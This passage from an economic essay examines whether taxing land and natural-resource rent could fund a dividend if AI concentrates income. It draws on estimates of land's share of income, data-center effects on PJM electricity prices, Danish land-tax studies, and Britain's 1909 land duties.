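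That rating deserves less weight than it seems to, because the model contains no land or energy, as Growiec and colleagues acknowledge. Equipment ends up with all the income partly because the model has no fixed factor that could earn a share. The doubt about land comes from Trammell and Patel's 5 percent figure, which Growiec and colleagues cite. Growiec and colleagues also expect that, in the long run, a tax on fixed factors would work much like a tax on capital, since computers and robots need land and energy to operate.

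Albrecht's reply to Trammell and Patel suggests that land could limit how much capital earns. If workers remain at all useful, capital can take all income only by growing without end. For that to happen, its return must stay above the minimum investors demand, however much capital already exists. In an illustration from Economic Forces, that minimum is 33 percent a year, of which 30 percent covers machines that wear out or become obsolete and 3 percent compensates people for waiting for their money. Albrecht mentions land only briefly, as one reason returns might fall below the minimum.

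Land's share of income in the two-input economy can depend heavily on s. Suppose capital starts out earning 40 percent a year before depreciation, and investors stop adding to it when the return falls to 33 percent. With s = 0.5, that happens once the capital stock has roughly tripled, and land's share settles at about 14 percent of income. With s = 1, it happens when the stock is about 47 times its original size. With s = 2, the return never falls below 38 percent, so capital keeps growing and land's share shrinks toward zero.

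On these assumptions, the tenfold growth that gives land 34 percent of income would therefore happen only if machines kept improving or investors accepted lower returns. Restrepo adds that AI may help expand the supply of land and energy, which is another reason for caution. The scarcity that would let land taxes raise a lot of revenue would also give people a reason to find ways around that scarcity.

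Trammell and Patel's objection is mainly about inequality. If the owners of machines receive 95 percent of income, taxing the other 5 percent will not narrow the gap between them and everyone else by much. Providing a basic income would take less revenue than closing that gap, and land rent might be enough to fund it even if land's share of income falls. In the case with s = 2, land rent is only 1.6 percent of income, but its dollar value is three times what it was at the start. Whether that would be enough to live on depends on how much rent there was at the start.

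## How large land and resource income is now and what it could pay each person

Estimates of income from land and natural resources range from about 1 percent to a third of national income. Most of that spread comes from differences in what economists include and how they convert land prices into yearly rent.

The 1 percent figure comes from official statistics for the United States in 2004. Gaffney (2008), in *The Hidden Taxable Capacity of Land*, explains why it is far too low. Landlords subtract depreciation before reporting their rents, and each new owner of a building can start depreciating it again. Farmers who own their fields record the income from the land as profit, and banks that lend against the land record their share as interest. People who own their homes pay no rent, so none appears in tax records. Gaffney cites an estimate that American homes were worth $11.1 trillion in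 1999. At 5 percent a year, the use of those homes was worth about half a trillion dollars, and Gaffney credits most of that to the land.

### What the 5 percent figure includes

Trammell and Patel's 5 percent comes from *The long-run relationship between per capita incomes and population size* (Eden and Kuruc, 2024). Eden and Kuruc studied whether a larger population makes people poorer by spreading natural resources more thinly. They found that natural resources' share of world income was about 3 percent in 2019 and has shown no trend since 1970, although the world's population has doubled.

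Eden and Kuruc use the World Bank's yearly series on resource rents for oil, gas, coal, minerals and timber. They estimate farmland income by multiplying the value of farm output by land's share of farming costs, which is 20 to 30 percent. If a country's farms produce 4 percent of GDP and land's share of costs is a quarter, farmland income is 1 percent of GDP. In mainly agricultural societies, land's share of total income can exceed 20 percent. Fossil fuels account for much of the worldwide total and most of its swings, so the worldwide average is a poor guide to resource income in a country that depends on oil.

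Eden and Kuruc leave out city land because people could build more cities, so they do not regard it as a fixed resource. That makes sense in a study of population, but the possibility of building more cities matters less for a tax, because the owner of a single plot did not create the city around it. Trammell and Patel accept that governments could now collect more than 5 percent of GDP from land. A city's residents and firms could in theory escape high rents by all moving somewhere cheaper, but they would struggle to coordinate the move.

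### Adding the land under cities

Kumhof, Tideman and colleagues (2021), in *Post-Corona Balanced-Budget Super-Stimulus*, include city land in their estimate of land value. They start with the net worth of American households, which averaged $89.1 trillion in 2015, and subtract $43.6 trillion for buildings, equipment, software and other things people have made. They treat the remaining $45.5 trillion, or 51 percent, as land.

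This subtraction probably overstates the value of land, because household net worth also includes government bonds and the value that brands and market power add to share prices, and these end up in the remainder. But several countries with more detailed land records have similar shares. Land and other natural assets make up about half of nonfinancial assets in Australia, Canada and Japan and more than half in Britain and South Korea, but only about 30 percent in Germany.

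In *Does Georgism Work?*, Doucet, a video-game analyst who supports Henry George's ideas, compares a dozen estimates of the value of American land in 2020, ranging from $19 trillion to $65 trillion. Doucet takes $24 trillion as a lower bound. That figure is the value of real estate in Federal Reserve data minus the cost of replacing the buildings. This method undervalues land because buildings can cost more to replace than they add to a property's value. The roller coasters at an old amusement park, for example, may be worth nothing to a buyer who wants the site for apartments. In 1993 the method put the land of all nonfinancial corporations at minus $4 billion.

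Doucet's upper bound of $44 trillion combines city land, valued from the sale prices of vacant plots, with about $2.8 trillion of farmland and $6.6 trillion of federal land and minerals. City land makes up nearly four fifths of the total, so Eden and Kuruc's share is lower than the others mostly because it leaves out cities.

Taxing rent requires an estimate of the yearly income from land, rather than its price. Kumhof and colleagues estimate this income for the United States in 2015 by dividing the total earnings of land, buildings and businesses, after depreciation, so that land and capital earn the same return after tax. Land's share is $1,805 billion, or 9.9 percent of GDP. They also assume that land prices rise 2 percent a year faster than inflation, which adds $910 billion and brings the total to 14.9 percent of GDP.

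Supporters of Henry George often give higher figures. Doucet reports that the economist Terrence Dwyer's figures for Australia imply 21 percent of national income, that Steven Cord estimated 24 percent for the United States, and that Fred Foldvary estimated a third. Doucet rejects Foldvary's figure because it relies on Dwyer's data, which do not support it.

The rate used to convert land prices into annual rents can account for most of the gap between 10 and 24 percent of GDP. In Kumhof and colleagues' figures, land earns about 4 percent of its price in rent each year. Jeffrey Johnson Smith, whose $44 trillion valuation Doucet prefers, uses 10 percent. Applying 10 percent to Kumhof and colleagues' $45.5 trillion valuation would raise land rent from 9.9 to 25 percent of GDP.

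Doucet assumes that annual rent is 5 to 8 percent of land value, which is the return buyers of American real estate typically earn. Even that is probably too high for land. Owners of buildings need extra income to replace them as they wear out, while landowners accept a lower rent if they expect the price to rise. At 5 percent, the $24 trillion valuation gives $1.2 trillion a year, or close to 6 percent of national income. A range of 5 to 10 percent of GDP therefore seems more defensible for the United States than an estimate above 20 percent.

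### Why rising land prices may not mean rising rent

Land prices have grown. *Land is back, it should be taxed, it can be taxed* (Bonnet, Chapelle and colleagues, 2021) compares private wealth with national income in five countries since the 19th century. In France and Britain, wealth fell sharply relative to income in the early 20th century and then recovered. Housing accounts for most of the recovery, and land accounts for most of the growth in housing wealth. In the United States and Canada, the ratio of wealth to income shows no long-run trend.

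Trammell and Patel cite a related result by the economist Matthew Rognlie. After excluding housing and adjusting for depreciation and prices, Rognlie found that the amount of capital and its share of income moved in opposite directions in 20th-century Britain and France. Outside housing, the two countries' history therefore gives little support to the idea that accumulating capital raises its share.

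Neither result shows that land rent has grown as fast as land wealth. Bonnet and colleagues find that rents played only a limited part in the rise. Land prices can rise while rents stay the same, for example when interest rates fall. A plot that rents for $5,000 a year sells for $100,000 to buyers who want a 5 percent return, and for $125,000 to buyers who will accept 4 percent. The higher price makes the owner richer, but a tax on the rent would collect no more.

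### The most a tax could collect

A land tax cannot take more than the land's full rent for long. Taxing the price of land does not avoid this limit, because buyers subtract future taxes from what they will pay, an effect economists call capitalization.

Take the plot that rents for $5,000 and sells for $100,000. A yearly tax of 5 percent of the price looks as if it would collect all $5,000. But a buyer who wants a 5 percent return and also owes a 5 percent tax will pay only $50,000, so the tax collects $2,500. If R is the rent, i the return buyers want and t the tax rate, the price falls to R/(i + t) and the yearly revenue is

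R × t/(i + t).

A 20 percent tax lowers the price to $20,000 and collects $4,000. Revenue approaches $5,000 as the rate rises but never reaches it.

Rising land prices do not increase the most a permanent tax could collect. Kumhof and colleagues point out that if the government takes the whole rent, land has no price, so there are no price gains to tax. On their figures, the limit is therefore 9.9 percent of GDP, not 14.9 percent.

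Much of that money already goes to governments. Kumhof and colleagues estimate that in 2015 American landowners paid $251 billion in property tax on their land and $418 billion in personal and corporate income tax on what it earned. Together these taxes took 37 percent of land rent. Taking the rest would have raised about another $1,137 billion, or 6.2 percent of GDP.

Gaffney argues that rent would grow if governments cut other taxes. A worker who keeps more of each paycheck can pay more to live near a good job, so landlords can charge more. If the whole tax cut passed into rent, a land tax could recover all of it, but total revenue would only return to its previous level. The effect makes it easier to replace other taxes with a land tax, but it does not provide extra money for a dividend.

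### What the income would pay each person

Suppose an economy roughly the size of the United States produces $30 trillion a year and has 340 million people. If land and natural resources earn 5 percent of that output and the government takes all of that income, it collects $1.5 trillion and can pay everyone about $4,400 a year. The table repeats the calculation with other shares, treating GDP and national income as equal.

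| What the estimate includes | Share of income | Yearly payment per person |
|---|---|---|
| Farmland, fuels, minerals and timber in 2019 (Eden and Kuruc) | 3% | $2,600 |
| The same resources at their upper limit (Trammell and Patel) | 5% | $4,400 |
| All private land, without price gains (Kumhof and colleagues) | 9.9% | $8,700 |
| Cord's estimate of American land rent (Doucet) | 24% | $21,200 |

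The US poverty line for a person living alone was $15,650 in 2025, so only the last of these payments would keep that person above it. Larger households would do better because each member would receive a full payment while sharing housing and a kitchen. The poverty line for a family of four was $32,150, and four payments would total about $17,600 with the 5 percent share and $34,900 with the 9.9 percent share.

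These are gross payments. If governments already collect 37 percent of the rent and spend it on schools and other services, about $3,200 of the $8,700 would have to come out of those services, and the remaining $5,500 would be new revenue.

Homeowners would pay the tax as well as receive the dividend. If a couple's plot is worth $200,000 before the tax and its annual rent would be 4 percent of that, they would owe $8,000 a year. Their two dividends of $8,700 each would leave them $9,400 a year ahead. However, the plot would lose nearly all its sale value, which would hurt a couple who had just borrowed to buy it.

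Revenue spent on other programs or tax cuts can't also be paid out as a dividend. Doucet points out that even the lowest estimate of land rent, $1.2 trillion, would have covered all of Social Security in 2019. Kumhof and colleagues would use the revenue to cut taxes on wages and profits. Either use would leave little or nothing for a dividend, and a government that had lost its revenue from wage taxes would be under strong pressure to keep the money.

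If output triples and land and resources still earn 5 percent of it, the payment rises to about $13,200 per person. If their share also rises to 34 percent, as one economic model allows, the payment reaches $90,000. The two changes may not happen together, because in that model, adding enough machinery to triple output raises the share only to 15 percent and the payment to about $39,700.

A $90,000 payment would also buy much less than $90,000 does now, because total rent in that case is about 20 times its present level on the same land. If rents rose equally everywhere, a plot that rents for $2,000 a year today would rent for about $41,000. The dividend would have grown by the same factor, so a person could still rent as much land as before. A dividend that pays out the whole rent lets each person rent an equal share of the country's land, by value, however expensive land becomes. This protects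 people from being priced off the land, which is the danger in the models where machines outbid workers. How much they have left for other things depends on how much of their share they need to live on.

### Whether AI is already raising this income

Eden and Kuruc's series ends too early to show any effect of the current AI boom. Electricity markets offer more recent evidence, because data centers need large amounts of power at particular places on the grid.

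PJM runs the largest electricity market in the United States, which serves about 66 million people. Besides paying for power, it holds auctions that pay power plant owners to be available in a future year. In July 2026 it secured 138,318 megawatts for 2028/2029 (PJM, 2026). The price hit the legal cap and the reserve shortfall grew (Howland, 2026, *PJM capacity prices hit price cap, reserve shortfall grows*). PJM's market monitor, an outside watchdog, attributes $6.3 billion of that auction's cost to data centers, along with nearly half of the $63.6 billion in charges from the last four auctions (Howland, 2026, *Data centers drove $6.3B in PJM capacity auction costs*).

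In *$12B of US ratepayers' money wasted on a modeling mistake*, Boswall, Knuhtsen and Eliahou Ontiveros (2026) of SemiAnalysis, a research firm that covers chips and data centers, put most of the blame on PJM. They estimate that errors in PJM's model of supply and demand cost customers $12 billion between 2025 and 2027. Even if they are right, that is well below the roughly $30 billion that the monitor attributes to data centers, although the two figures cover different periods.

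Either way, only part of these payments is rent, and very little of that rent comes from natural resources. The owner of an old power plant that would have run anyway earns economic rent when the price rises, because the owner gains without doing anything. But the high price is also meant to persuade companies to build more plants, and a tax that took the whole gain would remove their reason to build. The rent will shrink if new plants and power lines are built.

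Prices for sites beside substations would be better evidence of land rent, because the landowners did nothing to make the connection valuable. Even so, a new transmission line would give other sites the same advantage.

The sums are small next to land rent as a whole. Sharing the $6.3 billion equally among PJM's 66 million residents would give each about $95 for the year. For now, customers pay this money to the owners of power plants. PJM expects data-center demand to grow by as much as 70 gigawatts by 2038 and has asked federal regulators to approve an extra auction for new supply. PJM warns that the plan will work only if states protect households from the cost (Howland, 2026, *PJM files backstop auction plan at FERC to meet capacity shortfall*).

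### Taxing the electricity that machines use

A government could tax the electricity that AI and robots use. Gasteiger, Kuhn and colleagues (2025) study this as a substitute for a robot tax in *Electricity Use of Automation or How to Tax Robots?*. Electricity use is already metered. A tax office could in principle count industrial robots, but it would struggle to measure how much an algorithm is used or even to identify who owns it.

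Their model has ordinary capital, such as factory halls and assembly lines, and automation capital, such as robots and AI, which can fully replace workers. Investors move money between the two until both earn the same return. Suppose a robot and an ordinary machine each cost $1,000, and the robot uses 200 kilowatt-hours a year while the machine uses 100. A tax of 10 cents per kilowatt-hour costs the robot's owner $20 a year and the machine's owner $10, which lowers the return on the robot by two percentage points and on the machine by one. Investors therefore buy fewer robots. If the robot used less electricity per dollar than the machine, investors would shift money toward robots instead.

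The proposal therefore works only if automation capital uses more electricity per dollar than ordinary capital. Gasteiger and colleagues calculate that an industrial robot uses 2.05 kilowatt-hours per dollar, compared with 1.54 for American manufacturing capital, and conclude that robots probably meet this condition.

The comparison is seriously flawed because it sets 14 years of the robot's energy use against one year of factories' use. The robot's figure is its total use over that period, at 21,915 kilowatt-hours a year, divided by a price of $150,000. The manufacturing figure is the energy that factories used in 2018, divided by the value of their capital. Over a single year the robot uses only about 0.15 kilowatt-hours per dollar, roughly a tenth of the factory figure. Factories also burn gas and other fuels, so the difference in electricity alone is smaller, but these numbers are no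 evidence that robots use more.

Gasteiger and colleagues leave open whether AI uses more electricity per dollar than other capital. It could easily use less because its chips are expensive. A $30,000 server drawing one kilowatt all year would use about 0.29 kilowatt-hours per dollar of its price. Gasteiger and colleagues add that if AI does use less, governments could slow its adoption by cutting the electricity tax, but total electricity use would then rise.

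An electricity tax is also a weak way to pay for a dividend. Unlike a land tax, it discourages production, and companies can put new data centers in countries without one. Gasteiger and colleagues cite an estimate that data centers used 415 terawatt-hours in 2024, about 1.5 percent of the world's electricity. Taxing all of it at 5 cents per kilowatt-hour would raise about $21 billion. If all of that worldwide revenue went to the 340 million people in the earlier example, each would receive about $61 a year.

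## Denmark's land tax: who bears it and how land is valued

Danish municipalities have taxed land every year since 1926, so Denmark is a good place to test economists' predictions about land taxes. Owners of homes, farms, shops and rental buildings pay a yearly percentage of their plot's value, excluding buildings. They paid DKK 25.9 billion in 2026, according to B.T.'s *Ejendomsskatter løber op i 29 milliarder i år* (2026). That is about DKK 4,300, or roughly $650, for each of Denmark's six million residents, but municipalities spend it on services such as schools and elder care instead of paying a dividend. Together, the land tax and a smaller levy on commercial and public property raise only slightly more than 2.1 percent of the country's tax revenue.

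For many years each municipality chose a rate between 1.6 and 3.4 percent. A law that took effect in 2024 brought in new, higher valuations and cut the rate everywhere, in Copenhagen from 3.4 percent to about 0.5 percent. The cuts outweighed the higher valuations, and land tax revenue fell from DKK 30.4 billion in 2023 to 23.1 billion in 2024, according to Danmarks Statistik, the national statistics office. Revenue has grown since then, although municipalities may not raise the tax before 2029, according to Vejle Kommune's *Skatter*.

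Tax bills vary widely across Denmark. The average owner-occupied home owed DKK 7,966 in 2025, according to Danmarks Statistik's *Ejendomsbeskatningen 2025 og 2026* (2025). The average was DKK 29,683 in Rudersdal, a wealthy suburb north of Copenhagen, and DKK 2,220 in rural Vesthimmerland.

### Why the tax should fall on today's owner

A land tax does not make sites scarcer, so a landlord who already charges the most that tenants will pay cannot raise the rent. Instead, the price of the site falls to V = R/(i + t), where R is the yearly rent, i the return buyers want and t the tax rate. If a site rents for $50,000 a year and buyers want a 5 percent return, a 5 percent tax lowers its price from $1 million to $500,000. A new buyer pays $25,000 a year in tax and keeps the other $25,000, which is a 5 percent return on the purchase price, so the buyer is no worse off than before the tax.

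The person who owned the site when the government announced the tax has lost $500,000, the present value of $25,000 a year forever at a 5 percent interest rate. The owner can't avoid the loss by selling quickly, because buyers deduct the future tax from what they offer, and the price falls as soon as people believe the announcement. Repealing the tax would give a $500,000 gain to whoever owned the site at that time.

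The argument holds only if buyers think decades ahead and expect the tax to last. A buyer who considers only the first few years of tax bills will pay too much for the land and so share the burden with the seller.

### Two studies of the same reform

In 2007 Denmark reduced its 270 municipalities to 98. Neighboring towns that merged had to adopt a single land tax rate, so some owners' taxes rose and others' fell for reasons that had little to do with their local housing market. Høj, Rahbek Jørgensen and Schou (2017) used these tax changes in *Land Taxes and Housing Prices* to test whether prices respond as the formula predicts. *Fiscal Studies* published the paper in 2018 as *Land Tax Changes and Full Capitalisation*.

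In the merging municipalities, the land tax rate rose in 139 of 250 areas, from an average of 2.06 to 2.40 percent of land value, and fell in 105, from 2.61 to 2.35 percent. In 2003, before the government announced the reform, houses sold for almost the same average price in both groups. By 2007, the average price was DKK 78,000 lower in the areas where the tax had risen than in those where it had fallen.

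Høj and colleagues analyzed 211,209 sales of single-family houses between 2001 and 2008, controlling for each home's official valuation in 2001 and for changes in local income tax, which stood in for changes in public services. They measured the land tax as a share of the whole property's value. By 2007, each extra DKK 1 of yearly tax per DKK 1,000 of property value had lowered the price by 4.3 percent. Buyers therefore paid about DKK 43 less for each extra DKK 1 of yearly tax, which implies that they discounted future taxes at 2.3 percent a year. Danish government bonds paid 2.2 percent after inflation in those years, and fixed-rate mortgages cost 3.5 percent. Høj and colleagues had expected a discount rate between 2 and 3 percent, so they concluded that prices had absorbed the whole tax.

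Their estimate is imprecise, with a 95 percent confidence interval for the fall in prices of 2.0 to 6.5 percent. If buyers discounted at 2 percent, full capitalization would lower prices by 5 percent, so the data are consistent with anything from two fifths of the tax to more than all of it being capitalized into prices. The estimated effect also dropped by almost half in 2008. Høj and colleagues set that year aside because the financial crisis had begun and new assessments had raised land values by an average of 50 percent.

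Nielsson, Wroblewski and Yding (2024), in *The Incidence and Efficiency of Land Value Taxation*, studied the same reform with sales from 1995 to 2019 and found no effect on prices. They compared repeat sales of the same homes in neighboring towns that had merged, and also homes whose land made up different shares of their value. If buyers wanted a 3.4 percent return, roughly what Danish housing earned, a tax increase worth 1 percent of a home's value should have cut its price by about 29 percent. Nielsson and colleagues instead estimated a rise of 2.7 percent, with a confidence interval that excludes any fall larger than about 13 percent.

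Nielsson and colleagues trace the disagreement to vacation homes. Areas where the tax fell had more of them, and prices there were already on a different path around the time of the reform. When they included vacation homes and stopped controlling for how common they were, they got a discount rate of about 2.4 percent, almost the same as the earlier result. When they removed vacation homes and restored the control, the effect disappeared.

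The later study is more convincing because it explains the earlier result, but it doesn't prove that the tax has no effect on prices. When Nielsson and colleagues relied only on differences in tax rates between neighboring towns, they estimated a fall of 7.4 percent, about a quarter of the full effect, and could not distinguish it from zero. Buyers could also have easily overlooked the tax changes in the data Høj and colleagues used, which were typically about DKK 1,000 a year on a house worth DKK 1.55 million. They would be much more likely to notice a tax designed to collect most of the land rent.

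### When landlords can pass the tax on

Rent control may be one reason Danish prices did not fall. About half of Danish households rent, and rules limit what nearly all private landlords may charge. The most common rules let landlords add a tax increase to the rent.

Suppose the rules cap the rent of the $50,000 site at $50,000 plus any land tax, and that tenants would pay more than $100,000 for it. With no tax, the site sells for $1 million. After a 5 percent tax, the landlord raises the rent to $100,000, pays $50,000 in tax and keeps $50,000 as before. The site is still worth $1 million, and the tenant has paid the whole tax. The landlord can raise the rent only because the cap had kept it below what tenants were willing to pay. In an uncontrolled market, the landlord would already have been charging the most tenants would pay.

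Nielsson and colleagues have no data on rents, and they call part of this explanation speculative. It fits single-family houses poorly, since occupants own more than 80 percent of them, yet their prices did not fall either. Perhaps buyers compare buying a house with renting, so that controlled rents affect the prices even of houses that are not rented out.

If prices don't fall, tenants and later buyers share a burden meant for those who owned the land in 2007. When a land tax pays for a dividend, a tenant who receives $5,000 a year from the fund and pays $5,000 more in annual rent gains nothing. A government could prevent this by forbidding landlords from adding the tax to controlled rents.

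### Feldstein's objection

In 1977 the economist Martin Feldstein argued that owners would pass part of a land tax on to others even in a free market. People save for retirement by buying both land and capital, such as machines and buildings. A land tax lowers the price of land, so they put more of their savings into capital. The additional capital makes workers and land more productive, which raises wages and rents, but it lowers the return on capital.

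Dao and Edenhofer (2018), in *Feldstein Meets George*, set out a model of this kind, in which people work when young and live on their savings when old. Their model includes pollution. If pollution is left out, and labor earns 60 percent of income, capital 30 percent and land 10 percent, a 50 percent tax on land rent eventually increases the capital stock by 21 percent. Wages and pre-tax land rents rise by 6 percent. The return on capital falls by an eighth, so owners of capital bear part of the tax. The price of land falls by 40 percent instead of 50, because rents are higher and buyers accept a lower return.

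Two replies limit the objection. *Taxation of Economic Rents* (Schwerhoff, Edenhofer and Fleurbaey, 2020), a survey of the research, cites George Fane's 1984 distinction between land taxes with and without compensation for those who pay them. If the government gave landowners bonds equal to the value they had lost, savers would hold the bonds in place of the missing land value and would have no reason to buy more machines. Calvo, Kotlikoff and Rodriguez showed in 1979 that the burden stays on landowners if people care about their heirs as much as about themselves, because they then save more to make up for the taxes their children will owe.

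The 2007 reform cannot settle this question. It changed land taxes in particular towns, but Danish savers can invest anywhere, so any effect on the return to capital would have been the same on both sides of a municipal border. The mechanism also depends on wages, because young people in Dao and Edenhofer's model use their wages to buy land and machines. If wages nearly disappeared, there would be little saving to move from land to machines.

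### Whether a land tax encourages building

Nielsson and colleagues found no sign that Denmark's land tax pushed owners of empty plots to build on them, as Henry George expected a land tax to do. Between 2006 and 2015, towns where the tax went up added as much housing as neighboring towns where it went down, and empty plots were not built on any faster. The estimates rule out a difference of more than about 1 percent in total floor space for each percentage point of tax.

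The best-known evidence on the other side comes from Pittsburgh, which in 1979 and 1980 raised its tax rate on land to more than five times the rate on buildings. In a 1997 *National Tax Journal* article, Wallace Oates and Robert Schwab compared the value of building permits in the 1980s with the average for 1960 to 1979. The value rose by about 70 percent in Pittsburgh and fell by about 14 percent on average across 15 cities in the region.

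Oates and Schwab attributed the boom largely to a shortage of office space, but argued that the land tax helped because it let Pittsburgh raise money without increasing other taxes that would have discouraged construction. That is consistent with the Danish finding. A land tax does not itself make building more profitable, but replacing a tax on buildings with a land tax does. Pittsburgh returned to a single rate for land and buildings in 2001, after a reassessment sharply increased the taxable value of land.

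People often worry about homeowners who have valuable land but little cash. Nielsson and colleagues found that higher taxes did not cause Danish owners to sell, perhaps partly because retired people can cover the tax with a subsidized loan. But the share of homeowners older than 60 was about 6 percent lower for each percentage point of predicted tax increase. Since existing owners stayed, older buyers were probably choosing towns with lower taxes.

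### Whose wealth is in land

If AI makes a few people enormously rich, most of their wealth will probably be in company shares. Trammell and Patel note that real estate makes up about half of the wealth of poorer Americans, so a land tax could take a larger fraction of their wealth than of an AI founder's. Housing is also a large share of household wealth in other countries. *Optimal housing taxation with land scarcity and maintenance* (Bastani, Blomquist and colleagues, 2025) reports that the share was 61 percent in the median OECD country in 2017, ranging from 38 percent in Germany to 83 percent in Norway.

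In the International Monetary Fund working paper *Equity and Efficiency Effects of Land Value Taxation*, Schwerhoff, Edenhofer and Fleurbaey (2022) use American and French data to examine the problem. Richer households own more land, but it makes up a smaller share of their wealth. Middle-income households would therefore pay more than high-income households relative to their means, but less in dollars. Schwerhoff and colleagues conclude that low and middle earners would still get back more than they paid if the government used the revenue reasonably.

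Suppose 99 households each have $400,000 in wealth, including land worth $200,000, and one household has $40 million, including land worth $4 million. A tax that takes half the rent halves the value of the land. Each of the 99 loses a quarter of its wealth and the rich household loses a twentieth, so the tax by itself is regressive. If land returns 5 percent a year, the tax collects $5,000 a year from each ordinary household and $100,000 from the rich one. Divided equally, the revenue pays every household a dividend of $5,950. Each of the 99 gains $950 a year, and a tenant who joined them would gain nearly the whole dividend if the landlord could not raise the rent.

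Figures on housing also leave out land that people own through companies. Homeowners paid 60 percent of Denmark's land tax in 2025, according to Danmarks Statistik, and the rest came from farms, rental buildings, businesses and other property. When a company pays the tax, its shareholders bear the cost, and they tend to be richer than homeowners.

Land ownership in Denmark is unequal, but not extremely so. Nielsson and colleagues report that the top 30 percent of earners own nearly half of the land by value. In each income decile below the median, more than 60 percent of people own no property. Poor countries can be quite different. Schwerhoff and colleagues cite a study of developing economies where nearly all poor households farm their own land, which would make a flat land tax regressive. Exempting a small amount of land for each household would correct this.

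Even if these replies are right, a land tax would miss most of an AI fortune. A founder with $100 billion in shares and a $50 million house would owe land tax on the plot under the house and, indirectly, on the company's sites. Sharing the rest would require a tax on capital or consumption, or public ownership of shares.

### Separating the plot from the house

A land tax requires a separate value for land, which owners usually sell together with the buildings on it. Danish valuers start from sales of empty plots and from statistical models that explain house prices by size, age and location. If two identical houses sell for DKK 4 million in a Copenhagen suburb and DKK 1.5 million in a village, most of the DKK 2.5 million difference must be land value, because building costs are about the same in both places. Sales of empty plots in the village then show how much of the DKK 1.5 million is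 also land value. The method is weakest in city centers, where land is worth the most and hardly anyone sells an empty plot.

In their 2020 survey, Schwerhoff and colleagues conclude that valuers can value land well enough for practical purposes. But in 2013, Denmark's national audit office criticized official valuations for differing too much from home sale prices. The government stopped making new valuations while it designed a better system, and the 2011 assessments stayed in use into the 2020s.

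Land tax bills kept rising while assessments were frozen. Denmark had capped how fast the taxable value of a plot could increase each year, and after the housing boom of the early 2000s many taxable values were far below market prices, so they continued to climb toward the frozen assessments. Land tax revenue grew by 5.8 percent a year between 2007 and 2016, while disposable incomes grew by just under 3 percent, according to a written answer to Folketinget, the Danish parliament. Higher tax rates and new homes also contributed to the revenue growth. A cap like this favors owners whose land has gained the most value, because their taxable values lag furthest behind.

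The replacement system is still incomplete. Owners paid their 2025 bills on provisional values, and the tax authorities will recalculate the bills when final values arrive. A 2026 law extends a stopgap through 2027, updating older valuations with a price index instead of reassessing each property, according to the law firm Gorrissen Federspiel in Mondaq's *Denmark*. Buus Jensen's *Property assessments for commercial properties are being postponed again* reports that only a handful of nearly 500,000 commercial properties have received an individual valuation. Ambrosius (2026) writes in *Direktør* that the head of a Danish taxpayers' association wants to cap valuations until the agency catches up.

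Denmark can live with these errors because its rates are low. Suppose an assessor overvalues a site by a fraction e. The tax bill is then t(1 + e)V, and it equals the whole rent, (i + t)V, when

e = i/t.

With a return of 5 percent and a tax of 5 percent, the tax would take all the rent only if the assessor valued the site at twice its price. With a 20 percent tax, meant to collect four fifths of the rent, an overvaluation of 25 percent is enough. A government that wanted to fund itself from land rent would therefore need much more accurate valuations than Denmark has produced.

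The German state of Baden-Württemberg uses a simpler method. Germany's Federal Constitutional Court struck down the old property tax in 2018 because it relied on values from 1964. Most states replaced it with a tax on both land and buildings, but Baden-Württemberg has taxed only the land since 2025. The tax office multiplies a plot's area by a standard price per square meter, which local expert committees set for each zone from recorded sales. It then applies a rate of 0.13 percent, or 0.091 percent if the plot is mainly residential, and the municipality applies its own multiplier. A 500-square-meter plot at €800 per square meter is valued at €400,000. If it holds one house and the multiplier is 160 percent, the owner owes about €582 a year. The owners of six apartments on the same plot would split that bill, paying about €97 each.

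Owners of older houses with large gardens have challenged the law in court. They argue that a tax that ignores buildings treats unequal properties as equal, and that one price for a whole zone is too crude. The state's tax court ruled against two of them in June 2024, and they appealed to the Federal Fiscal Court, Germany's highest court for tax cases. An owner can replace the standard price with an expert's valuation, but only if the two differ by more than 30 percent. At these rates, a 30 percent error on the €400,000 plot adds only about €175 a year to the bill.

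## Britain's land duties of 1909 and recent votes on land taxes

Britain's land duties set off a crisis that ended the House of Lords' veto. They lasted ten years, compared with a hundred so far for Denmark's land tax.

David Lloyd George, finance minister in a Liberal government, proposed the land duties on 29 April 1909 in the People's Budget, which also raised taxes on high incomes to help pay for old-age pensions. The boldest, the increment value duty, took £1 of every full £5 by which a site rose in value after April 1909, according to *HC Deb 11 May 1909 vol 4 cc1738-90* (1909) in Hansard, the official record of Parliament. It was due when the owner sold the land, leased it out or died. A plot worth £1,000 in 1909 and £1,400 at its sale in 1914 would owe £80. A reversion duty took a tenth of what a landlord gained when a lease ended. Owners of undeveloped building land would pay a halfpenny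 in the pound each year, about 0.2 percent of the land's value. The government also planned to tax minerals still in the ground, but replaced this with a yearly duty of 5 percent on the rents that landowners received from mines.

Henry George's followers had wanted a simpler system than the 1909 duties. According to *The Lloyd George Land Taxes* (2011), they planned for the state to value every site without its buildings, tax that value at a low but gradually rising rate, cut other taxes to match and distribute any money left over. Under the 1909 duties, most owners owed nothing in most years, and nobody received a dividend.

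Many Liberals supported the duties anyway because they required a national valuation of land, which local councils could later use to tax sites instead of buildings. According to Murray (2014), the Lords had "butchered" a bill to value land in Scotland in 1908, and supporters of land taxes in the Commons then urged the government to put valuation into the next budget, which by custom the Lords did not touch.

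### Two elections in one year

Walter Long, a Conservative landowner, founded the Budget Protest League and called the budget an unconstitutional way of passing a measure the Lords had already refused. He also warned that landowners short of cash would have to cut jobs on their estates. On 30 November 1909 the Lords broke with custom and rejected the whole budget by 350 votes to 75.

The government called an election for January 1910, in which the Liberals fell from 397 seats to 274, two more than the Conservatives and their Liberal Unionist allies. They stayed in office with the support of Irish and Labour members. Voters were also choosing between free trade and tariffs and deciding how much power the Lords should have, so the result was not a verdict on land taxes alone. The budget became law in April. A second election in December, fought mainly over the Lords, barely changed the number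 of seats each party held, and the Parliament Act of 1911 took away the Lords' power to block money bills.

### Why Parliament repealed the duties

The government now had to value every site in the country as it stood on 30 April 1909. Prime Minister H. H. Asquith expected this to take 500 officials four years and cost £2 million, according to *The Battle of the Budget*, an August 1909 newspaper report in the Papers Past archive. For the first year, he estimated a cost of £300,000 and receipts of about £325,000, plus £350,000 from minerals. On the government's own figures, the duties that needed the valuation would barely cover its cost at first. In practice, the valuation cost far more than those duties ever raised.

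The duties' design explains much of this. The increment value duty taxed only gains made after April 1909, so Lloyd George expected it to raise only £50,000 in the first year (Hansard, *HC Deb 29 April 1909 vol 4 cc537-9*, 1909). He predicted that it would eventually become "a fruitful source of revenue." But each tax bill required two valuations of the bare site, years apart, and an owner could put off the duty by not selling. The duty on undeveloped land was charged every year, but it came to only about £2 on a £1,000 plot. Moffet (1919), in *Land Taxes and Mineral Right Duties*, a handbook for surveyors, calls the Act "of a very complex nature."

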